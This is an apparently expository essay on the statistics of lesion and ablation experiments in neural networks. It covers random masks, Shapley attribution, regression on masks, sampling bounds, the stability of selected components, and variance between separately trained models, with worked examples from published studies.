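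Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes his 1995 follow-up study with Chater. As they made the networks larger, the double dissociations became single dissociations, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular items. To test whether a network is large enough, Bullinaria divides each unit's contribution to an output by the total of all contributions. If the ratio is far below 1, losing one unit hardly matters. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions exceeded the total, and others cancelled them out. With 100 hidden units, very few did. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units to avoid such effects.

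Bullinaria later produced a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units by making the irregular items about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones. Light damage then harmed mostly the regular items, and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. This reversal depends on the severity of the damage, not on a lucky draw, so it would remain after averaging over masks.

In reply to Plaut, Bullinaria argues that the two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so the disagreement is mainly about what to call a module. This explains the average effect of each pathway, but not why different lesions of one pathway had opposite effects. The opposite effects may be due to the network's small size, since its hidden and correcting layers had only ten units each.

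Even in a large network, a single critical weight, like the one in Llama-7B, could produce large dissociations between random masks. The ratio test or a direct search for critical weights is therefore a better check than the number of units.

Even a repeatable double dissociation need not reveal separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that share almost all of their machinery, except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component produces a perfect dissociation. Inferring separate systems from this would be like inferring two digestive systems because one person is allergic to prawns and another to peanuts. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, replies that neuropsychologists never needed the inference to be a proof, because they look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and that can still be separate modules.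 For random lesions, chance is a rival explanation, and researchers can measure how well it explains the result by drawing more masks. Juola and Plunkett see this as an advantage of networks over patients, since a researcher can lesion one network repeatedly and rely on averages instead of unusual cases.

### How to report a search

The simplest remedy is to report all the draws. Yang and colleagues count a patient as a success whether 40 of 50 seeds match that patient at the chosen setting or only one does. Reporting the share of matching seeds for each patient would distinguish these cases. A study that reports a maximum should also state how many draws and settings it was taken from.

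When a study searches over settings, it can choose them with some seeds and test them with others:

1. Divide the 50 seeds into two groups of 25.
2. Choose the best setting for each patient by its average over the first group.
3. Report how well that setting does with the second group.

If all 4,000 settings were equally good and the results were independent and normally distributed, the best average in the first group would still be about 0.7 single-draw standard deviations too high. The second group would remove this error.

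A particular draw cannot be tested with new seeds, because they produce different lesions. If a researcher uses one damaged model to represent one patient, the model has to predict data that were not used to choose it. For example, the researcher could choose the draw using half of the pictures and test it on the other half, or choose it using the patient's first session and test it on the second. The chosen model should also predict that patient's responses better than models chosen for other patients do.

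A null model should get the same search as the real one, with equal numbers of settings and seeds and the same rule for choosing the best. Yang and colleagues could do this without running LLaVA again by inventing patients from the category counts of different people, scaling each profile to 175 answers, and searching the existing 200,000 outputs for matches. If nearly all the invented patients had a match, the 97.8 percent figure would be little evidence about aphasia. Likewise, if a targeted lesion is the most damaging of 50 candidate sets, each random control should be the most damaging of 50 random sets. When the probability of a single random result is known, the threshold can be calculated with a formula. For the best of 50 independent draws to be significant at the 5 percent level, a single draw must have at most a 0.1 percent chance of doing as well.

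To test for a double dissociation between components, researchers can subtract the loss on task B from the loss on task A for every mask, then compare each component's average difference. A double dissociation requires averages with opposite signs, each clearly different from zero. The results of Malharin and colleagues seem to include one, since damage to one set of connections mainly harmed abstract words and damage to the other mainly harmed concrete words. Within the first set, different draws also produced opposite deficits, which this comparison would average out.

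## Ranking many components from random lesions

Some studies rank hundreds or thousands of components by importance. Removing each one alone and comparing the damage misses components that back each other up. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes the same problem in genetics, where deleting one gene often has little effect because of duplicates and alternative pathways. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that localizing function in even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning several elements at once. A researcher can remove many randomly chosen components at once, then work out each one's contribution.

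Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with random combinations of lesions in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, while removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One input excites it and its connection to itself inhibits it, so the player freezes without that connection. In random combinations of lesions, neuron 0 had the largest average effect of any neuron. The single lesion measures the effect of losing neuron 0 from an intact network, while the average measures the effect of losing it from networks with various other lesions.

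### Random removal orders

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and C passes on a signal that either A or B can supply. The network scores 60 points if C and at least one of A and B are present, and zero otherwise. Lesioning C alone lowers the score by 60 points, while lesioning A or B alone doesn't change it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesions:

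1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order, and record how far performance drops at each step.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the drops for each component.

The example has only six possible orders:

| Removal order | Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
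| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 10 | 40 |

In symbols, the value of component i is

φ_i = E[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v is performance and S is the set of components that come after i in a random removal order. The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every component removed, here 60 points.

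Components that can substitute for one another share the credit for their joint work, so each member of a large group gets little. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra's string section. Each player has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, but losing the whole section would ruin the performance. A list of the top ten components could therefore leave out every member of an essential group.

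### Regression on masks

The other method tests the network under many random masks and fits a linear equation to the results:

y = b + Σ w_i x_i,

where y is performance and x_i is 1 if the mask keeps component i and 0 if it removes it. The coefficient w_i estimates what keeping the component is worth.

With s = 0.5, all eight masks of the example are equally likely. Performance averages 45 points over the masks that keep C and zero over the others, so w_C = 45. It averages 30 points with A and 15 without, so w_A = 15, and the same holds for B. The intercept b is −15. The equation correctly predicts 60 points for the intact network, but it predicts 30 points when only A and B are removed, while the true result is zero.

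If the mask treats every component independently, w_i is the average effect of component i when each of the others is missing with probability s. The coefficients therefore depend on severity:

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lesions | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Regression, s = 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 70.2 |
| Regression, s = 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| Regression, s = 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 22.2 |
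| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

The five rows differ only because the components interact. The Shapley value is the average of the regression coefficient over all severities from 0 to 1. This is because giving every component a random removal time between 0 and 1 produces a random order, and when component i is removed at time s, each of the others has already been removed with probability s.

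The choice between the methods thus depends partly on how much other damage the network should have when each component is scored. Regression suits a question about lesions of one size. The Shapley value covers every size, but in a large network most sizes contribute nothing. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) removed filters (the units of an image network) from the network Inception-v3 in random order. The network stopped working after losing about 10 percent of them, so nearly all the drops happen in the first tenth of each order. Both members of a backup pair fall within that tenth in only 1 order in 100, so random orders can miss backups too.

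### Draws for a guaranteed precision

Suppose that performance lies between 0 and 1, so that each drop lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent drops can stray from the true value:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2).

For N components, the probability that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most N times as large (the union bound). Keeping that probability below δ takes

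m = (2/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

orders. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 173,000 orders. Each order takes up to 144 tests of a damaged network, or 25 million tests in total. The number of components matters little, since 17,216 components would need about 269,000 orders. Precision matters much more, as it does for any average.

Real studies usually need far fewer orders than Hoeffding's inequality gives, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which every drop is −1 or 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.05 and the averages are roughly normal, about 320 orders give the same precision for all 144 heads.

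The standard deviations are likely to be small. If removing a head never improves performance, the drops in one order are never negative and add up to at most 1. Their squares then also add up to at most 1, so the average variance across the 144 heads is at most 1/144, or a standard deviation of 0.083. If every head had that standard deviation, about 890 orders would be enough. But a few heads can vary much more, and rare large drops make the normal approximation unreliable, as they do for any average over masks.

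For regression with m masks, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

τ / √( m · s(1 − s) ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the regression's errors. With τ = 0.05 and s = 0.25, estimating all 144 coefficients to within 0.01 takes about 1,700 masks. A mask needs only one test, whereas 320 orders need up to 46,000. Regression is cheaper because every mask provides information about every component, but it has to use more masks than there are components.

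### Spending draws on the components in doubt

A study that only wants the top k components does not need precise values for the rest. Bandit methods, which get their name from the problem of choosing between slot machines, save draws as follows:

1. Keep a confidence interval for every component's value.
2. Find the current k-th largest estimate, which is the cut-off.
3. Take new samples only for components whose intervals include the cut-off.
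4. Stop when no interval extends past the cut-off by more than a chosen tolerance on both sides.

The bandit method soon stops sampling components that are clearly important or clearly unimportant. Ghorbani and Zou used it to find the top 100 filters in two image networks. They also stopped each removal order once the network had failed, which reduced computation by about another factor of ten. In SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method needed 8.7 percent as many on average. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule.

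For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 orders, which took 21 hours on 100 machines. With the settings they report, 3,000 orders are too few to satisfy their own stopping rule. The k-th filter lies at the cut-off, so it remains in doubt until its interval is narrower than the tolerance of ±0.0001. Their formula for the interval includes a term of about 7/(t − 1) after t samples, so reaching that tolerance takes about 70,000 samples even if the variance is zero. After 3,000 orders, the interval is still at least ±0.0023.

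The ranking is still informative, because Ghorbani and Zou tested it on new images. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, while removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The top filters therefore matter, but the test does not establish that the 90th filter belongs in the list and the 110th does not.

### Draws in other studies

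The earliest versions of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis were limited to small networks because they needed the network's performance, measured or approximated, under every combination of lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) developed versions for larger networks in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders and found that more orders gave consistent values, though they warn that other networks may need more. For interactions between pairs of connections, they used only 100 orders to save computing time. They looked only at interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, and acknowledge that this threshold was arbitrary and affected how many they found.

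Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used regression on masks for much larger numbers of components, with a separate regression for each test input. To check the results, they predicted the effects of new random masks and correlated the predictions with the true effects:

| Network | Components | Severity | Masks | Masks per component | Correlation |
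|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.66 |

In ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single lesions gave a correlation of only 0.34. In ResNet-18, using a fifth of the masks lowered the correlation from about 0.70 to 0.65, so the method had largely converged by 10,000 masks. Regressions fitted at 5 percent severity better predicted the effects of light lesions, while those fitted at 10 percent better predicted the effects of heavier ones, as expected if the coefficients depend on severity.

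Predictions can correlate well with measured results even when the ranking of components is poor, because the prediction for a mask adds up hundreds or thousands of coefficients whose errors partly cancel, while a ranking depends on each coefficient separately. Using the coefficients to choose lesions gives stronger evidence about the ranking. When Shah and colleagues removed eight filters chosen this way from ResNet-50, accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66 to 20 percent and overall accuracy stayed the same.

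Rankings from single lesions can also work well, at least as a starting point. To find aphasia-like lesions, *Language Impairment as a Lens* ranked attention heads by their separate effects, then added them in that order and tested them jointly. This method reached its target in 38 of 42 settings, while a search that sampled up to 1,280 random sets of heads, gradually favouring the better ones, succeeded in 23. Testing the heads together can correct some errors in a single-lesion ranking, and 1,280 sets may have been too few for the random search.

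### Whether the same components are selected again

A study that reports the top components should check whether new draws would select the same ones. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when found by EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection and keeps the strongest connections as a circuit. EAP-IG uses no random masks, so the variation came from the inputs. For three language models and three tasks, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search on each sample. Two circuits for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset,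 so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is surprising, and the lower figure may overstate the instability.

The method's settings mattered even more. On a task about comparing years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, yet their answers differed from the full model's on similar shares of inputs, 20 and 19 percent.

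Later work suggests that some of this variation is avoidable. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by an average gradient. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead divided the change into small steps and multiplied each step by its own gradient. Over four subsets of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. But the paper also found that the model used different circuits for sentences built from different templates. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. More prompts cannot remove this difference, because an average over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each.

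### Three sets of heads

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. They shortlisted 192 of the 384 heads, tested these one at a time, then built up a set of at most 12 by testing heads together. For prompts with the symbols in random order, they report sets of 8, 7 and 6 heads from three seeds. Changing the seed redrew the prompts but not the lesions.

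| Heads (layer.head) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Times selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 14.7, 15.10, 17.3, 19.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 19.6 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| 12.14 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 16.1, 16.14 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |

The Jaccard indices between the sets of heads were 6/9 for seeds 0 and 1, 5/9 for seeds 0 and 2, and 6/7 for seeds 1 and 2. Each pair of sets shared five or six heads, far more than the average of 0.13 expected for two random sets of seven. Part of the disagreement comes from the set sizes, because a set of eight and a set of six cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.75.

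The effect of removing the selected heads varied much less across seeds than the list of heads did. Over five seeds, removing them cancelled 86.6 percent of the model's response to the symbols on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With seeds 1 and 2, the method selected head 12.14 and neither of the heads in layer 16, while with seed 0 it did the reverse. These heads might be interchangeable, but three sets are too few to tell.

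For three other arrangements of the symbols, all five seeds gave identical sets. That says nothing about stability, because the prompts were also identical.

### Ranks near the cut-off

New draws rarely affect a component far above the cut-off. If two estimates have independent errors with the same standard error, the probability that they come out in the wrong order depends on the distance between the true values:

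| Distance between true values, in standard errors | Probability of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

Typically, a few components have large values and most are close to zero, so the gaps between values shrink further down the list. A cut-off at rank 100 is likely to fall among many nearly equal values. Quadrupling the number of draws doubles every distance in this table, but it cannot separate components with equal true values.

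Li and colleagues prove how large the gap must be to guarantee the correct top m. For n independent pairs of prompts, the scores at ranks m and m + 1 must differ by more than

2ν √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / n ),

where ν measures the spread of a head's score between pairs and is at least its standard deviation. With 384 heads, 48 pairs and δ = 0.05, the gap must exceed 1.27ν. For a gap of 0.1ν, the guarantee needs about 7,700 pairs. The theorem applies only to their initial shortlist and, like Hoeffding's inequality, it is cautious.

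### Reporting selection frequencies

A single list hides the difference between a component that every draw selects and one that only just passed the cut-off. A study can show it by repeating the whole selection with new draws and reporting how often each component appears:

1. Redraw everything that the claim should generalise over, such as masks, removal orders and prompts.
2. Repeat every step of the selection, including any shortlist and stopping rule.
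3. For each component, report its average value and the fraction of repeats that selected it.
4. Report the number of repeats, the sizes of the sets and their average overlap.

Three repeats are too few to give a useful estimate of how often a head is selected. At the 95 percent confidence level, a head that appears in three sets out of three could have a selection probability as low as 37 percent. If it appears in 100 out of 100, the lower limit is 97 percent.

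Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A fixed threshold is stricter for small sets, because replacing one component lowers the index to 0.71 in a set of six but only to 0.98 in a set of 100. Reporting how often each component is selected avoids this problem and shows which components are uncertain.

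Resampling the existing masks or removal orders gives approximate frequencies without any new lesions. This works well for removal orders, since each one provides a complete set of drops. For regression, resampling requires many more masks than components, because each resample contains only about 63 percent of the original masks. With 1.8 masks per component, as in Phi-2, each resample would have 1.14 distinct masks per component, barely enough to fit the equation.

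## Differences between separately trained networks

Testing more masks makes the result for one trained network more precise, but it cannot show whether a network trained the same way from another seed would give the same result. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained network, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the design, the data and the training method. A claim about "transformers of this size" is about the procedure, and each trained network is one draw from it.

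### Masks within networks

Suppose that a researcher trains T networks from different seeds and tests M new masks on each. Let σ²_train be the variance between networks in the average damage from a lesion, and σ²_mask the variance between masks within a network. The variance of the overall average is

σ²_train/T + σ²_mask/(T·M).

The number of masks appears only in the second term. (The budget formula for masks and prompts is different because there every mask met every prompt, while here each mask belongs to one network.) With a standard deviation of 3 points between networks and 6 points between masks, the designs compare as follows:

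| Design | Training term | Mask term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 50 masks | 9 | 0.72 | 3.1 |
| 1 network, endless masks | 9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 networks, 5 masks each | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 50 networks, 1 mask each | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

A researcher with one network would not notice the problem. The 50 masks would give a standard error of 6/√50, or 0.85 points, which is correct for that network but less than a third of the true standard error for the procedure. With ten networks, the researcher should average the five masks within each network and calculate the standard error from the ten averages. Treating all 50 results as independent would give a standard error of about 0.94 points instead of 1.27.

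The best number of masks per network depends on how much a new network costs compared with a new mask:

M = √( (cost of a network / cost of a mask) · (σ²_mask / σ²_train) ).

In the example, the researcher would test 200 masks per network if training a network took as much compute as testing 10,000 masks. If the researcher could download trained networks, and preparing each one took as long as testing four masks, they would test only four masks per network.

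### Why head 3 has no fixed counterpart

Averaging over networks requires knowing which components correspond. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 changes only their numbering. A layer of 16 heads has about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent orderings, and chance determines which one training produces. The order of feed-forward units is arbitrary in the same way. Training can also put a function in a different layer or spread it over more heads.

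Researchers have to match components across separately trained networks by function. They can run the same test on every network, find the components that perform the function in each, and lesion those. They should measure the damage on new inputs.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained six networks with 51 million parameters on short stories, mixed with texts that state a secret code word and later ask for it. All six learned to give the word. To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how much each head's output varied across 2,000 texts. A head that looks up the code word produces a different output for each word, while a head that always attends to the same position produces nearly the same output every time. The heads whose variety changed most during training were different in every network:

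| Training seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| 149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| 256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| 123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

Head 13 of layer 7 appears three times, which could easily be chance. With this many selections in layer 7, some head would appear at least three times about a quarter of the time even if the heads were picked at random.

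Xu then removed each network's heads from the other networks, and gives accuracies for two of the six:

| Heads removed | Accuracy, seed 42 (%) | Accuracy, seed 271 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 52.6 |
| Heads found with seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| Heads found with seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8 | 27.3 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4 | 51.8 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 84.7 | Not reported |

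The heads found with seed 271 have no role in the network from seed 42. Even removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered that network's accuracy only to 82.6 percent. But removing the layer 0 heads found with seed 42 halved the accuracy of the network from seed 271. This contradicts the claim in one of the paper's figure captions that heads from one network have no effect in another.

Xu concludes that both networks use the same four heads in layer 0. This would be an unlikely coincidence, since two random choices of four heads out of 16 match only once in 1,820 times. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four heads from layer 0 harms the second network. Removing random heads from that layer would test this, but the random control for the second network covers only layers 6 and 7.

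The network from seed 271 also did better on harder texts with longer gaps, reaching 66 percent accuracy compared with 33 percent for seed 42. Xu connects this with that network's use of more layers, but with only two networks, any other difference between them could explain it equally well.

### The same head in a different layer

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a more regular pattern in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters and 24 attention heads. They looked for heads that connect an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the standard version of the model, one head in layer 3 gave 76 percent of its attention to the word before "lamb". Disabling this head and another in the same layer reduced the agreement between the model's representations and human judgements of meaning. Disabling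 two other heads in the layer reduced it less.

Rivière and Trott then tracked attention in nine more networks trained from different seeds. In all of them, attention to the informative word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the networks and in layer 4 in the rest.

Suppose removing this head lowers the score by 10 points in every network and removing any other head has no effect. A study that always lesions the strongest head in layer 3 would find the right one in only half the networks. It would report an average drop of 5 points with a standard deviation of 5 between networks, although all of them depend equally on such a head. Poor matching can therefore look like training-seed variance. Rivière and Trott lesioned only the standard version, so whether the nine networks depend equally on their heads is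 unknown.

Heads that match on one test can also differ on another. In the standard version, two heads in layer 3 attended to the informative word in the original sentences. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of them still attended to "friendly", while the other switched to "of". Using only the original sentences, they could not have distinguished a head that follows the adjective from one that mostly follows the previous word.

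Rivière and Trott describe the training text as identical and in the same order for every network, so they attribute the differences between networks to initial weights. However, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained and released these networks in *PolyPythias*, changed both the initial weights and how the text was shuffled and packed into batches, so either change could have moved the head.

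### One frozen model inside five new agents

Matching is unnecessary when every network contains the same lesioned part. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) built one layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B into an agent that moves cubes in a robot simulation. Training kept the layer's weights frozen and changed only the parts around it.

In an earlier test on English text, head 28 of layer 26 had stood out for attending to matching words. Removing it from the trained agent lowered the success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 percent over 30 attempts. Removing head 5, which had scored low on the text test, lowered it to 46.7 percent. When Bektursun removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, removing head 28 did the fourth most damage.

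These results come from one training run. Bektursun retrained the agent with five seeds, including the original one, and repeated the comparison between the two heads. The ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. The first run gave the highest ratio, and the other four average about 1.5. Ablating head 28 did more damage than ablating head 5 in every run, with a one-sided p-value of 0.039, so the difference is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed. The rank of fourth comes from the first run alone and could change with another seed.

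The ratio also depends on the choice of control. In the first run, removing an average head from the layer caused a drop of 25.9 points, compared with 16.7 for head 5. Removing head 28 did 2.1 times as much damage when compared with the average head, but only 1.2 times as much when compared with three heads with output weights of similar size.

All five agents contain the same copy of Gemma, so the five seeds show only how the result varies between agents built on that copy, not how it would vary between language models trained like Gemma.

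### Retraining without a part

A retraining ablation always compares separately trained networks, so training-seed variance affects it directly. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, studied residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Babariya trained networks with 124 million parameters with and without these connections, using the same five seeds for each version. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

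| Residual connections | Mean loss ± standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 4.577 ± 0.012 | 4.560–4.592 |
| Attention only | 6.037 ± 0.355 | 5.662–6.508 |
| Feed-forward only | 7.569 ± 0.001 | 7.568–7.570 |
| None (one seed) | 7.584 | – |

Removing the feed-forward connections raised the loss by 1.46 (95 percent interval about ±0.44) and made the standard deviation 30 times as large. Five runs per version is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out chance as the cause of the larger spread. If the true spreads were equal, one variance would be more than 9.6 times the other only about 5 percent of the time, and the measured ratio is nearly 900. Removing the attention connections instead raised the loss even more and almost eliminated the spread, probably because these networks learned hardly more than those with no residual connections.

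A pilot on the full network would therefore be a poor way to choose the number of seeds. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two designs would take only a few runs of each if both have the full network's spread, but about 200 runs of each if both have the spread of the attention-only version.

Matched seeds help little in this study. Residual connections have no weights of their own, so the same seed can give every version the same initial weights. The training batches and dropout also match if the program draws them in the same way. Babariya used the same fixed test batches for every version, so differences in test data don't affect the comparison. But the versions process signals differently from the first step, so their weights soon diverge during training, and their components may not correspond by the end.

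Pairing the runs by seed cannot make the difference much more precise, because the full network varies so little that there is hardly any shared variation to subtract. The standard deviation of the paired differences must lie between 0.343 and 0.367, whatever the correlation between the paired results.

The same seed can give very different results in another computing environment. The full network reached a loss of 3.263 in an earlier run with seed 1337, but every full network in the later experiment, which included that seed, had a loss of at least 4.560. The gap is over 100 times the standard deviation between seeds. Babariya sensibly compares versions only within one computing environment. The ± 0.012 describes variation within that environment and is of little use for predicting what another laboratory would measure.

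### Resampling networks and test items

An interval for the procedure has to allow for the choice of test items as well as the choice of networks. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this. For a lesion study with several masks per network, it works as follows:

1. For every network and test item, average the damage over that network's masks.
2. Draw T networks with replacement from the T available ones, and draw the same number of items as in the test, also with replacement.
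3. Average the damage over the drawn networks and items.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95 percent of the averages as the interval.

A lesion study compares each damaged network with its own intact version, so the two are always resampled together. Sellam and colleagues call this a paired design and give the removal of attention heads as an example. A study that compares two independently trained groups of networks should resample the networks separately for each group but use the same items for both.

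One study measured gender bias in 25 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, each trained with a different seed. The measure was the correlation between a model's choice of pronoun for 60 occupations and the actual shares of women and men in them. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 in a paired comparison, with each network as its own baseline).

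They also compared this further training with training 25 new networks on the swapped text from the start. The new networks had a lower average correlation, 0.192 compared with 0.256, but the p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With only the seeds resampled, the difference seems well established for these 60 occupations. It is much less certain for other occupations.

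Like any bootstrap, the Multi-Bootstrap is less reliable with small samples. It understates the networks' contribution to the standard error by about 11 percent with five networks and about 2 percent with 25.

### Released sets of training runs

Few researchers have the computing power to train many networks. Each of the 25 BERT models took 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's AI chips. But once someone releases such a set, others can lesion every network in it without training their own.

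PolyPythias is the most useful set for studying current designs, because its networks write text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new networks at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original Pythia models, there are ten per size. They saved each network at 154 points during training, so researchers can also study when a component takes on its function. An earlier project, Mistral, released ten GPT-2 models in two sizes, each saved about 600 times during training.

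The networks in PolyPythias usually reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. On two science tests, agreement between networks of the same size was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

Two of the ten largest networks were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training and unusual final accuracy. A random sample of three of these networks would include neither outlier 47 percent of the time. A lesion study should therefore report results for each network.

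Researchers could also use PolyPythias to test some earlier findings directly. For example, Li and colleagues found their sets of evidence heads in a single copy of Pythia-410M. They could now repeat the search on nine others.

### When only one network exists

There is no public set of repeated runs for most large models. A researcher with one network can still make three kinds of claim:

- What a lesion does to this network. For a model with many users, this can matter more than what a hypothetical second copy would do.
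- That the training procedure can produce a network with a certain property. One example is enough.
- That a supposed rule has an exception. One network without the predicted component refutes the claim that all such networks have it.

Testing one network cannot show that a property is typical of networks trained the same way. If all T networks tested have the property, the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the share of such networks that have it is 0.05^(1/T), which is 5 percent for one network, 61 percent for six, 74 percent for ten and 89 percent for 25.

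Smaller networks cannot reliably supply the missing estimate of σ²_train. Babariya's networks with only attention residuals had a standard deviation of 0.003 at 10 million parameters and 0.355 at 124 million, although the data and training also differed between the two sizes. In PolyPythias, outliers appeared only at the largest size.

Checkpoints from one training run share their initial weights and much of their training, so they are not separate draws. The same is true of fine-tuned versions of one model. Models from different developers are more independent, but they also differ in design and data. If a lesion has the same effect in all of them, the finding is probably general, but if the effects differ, the researcher cannot tell whether the cause is the design, the data or the seed.
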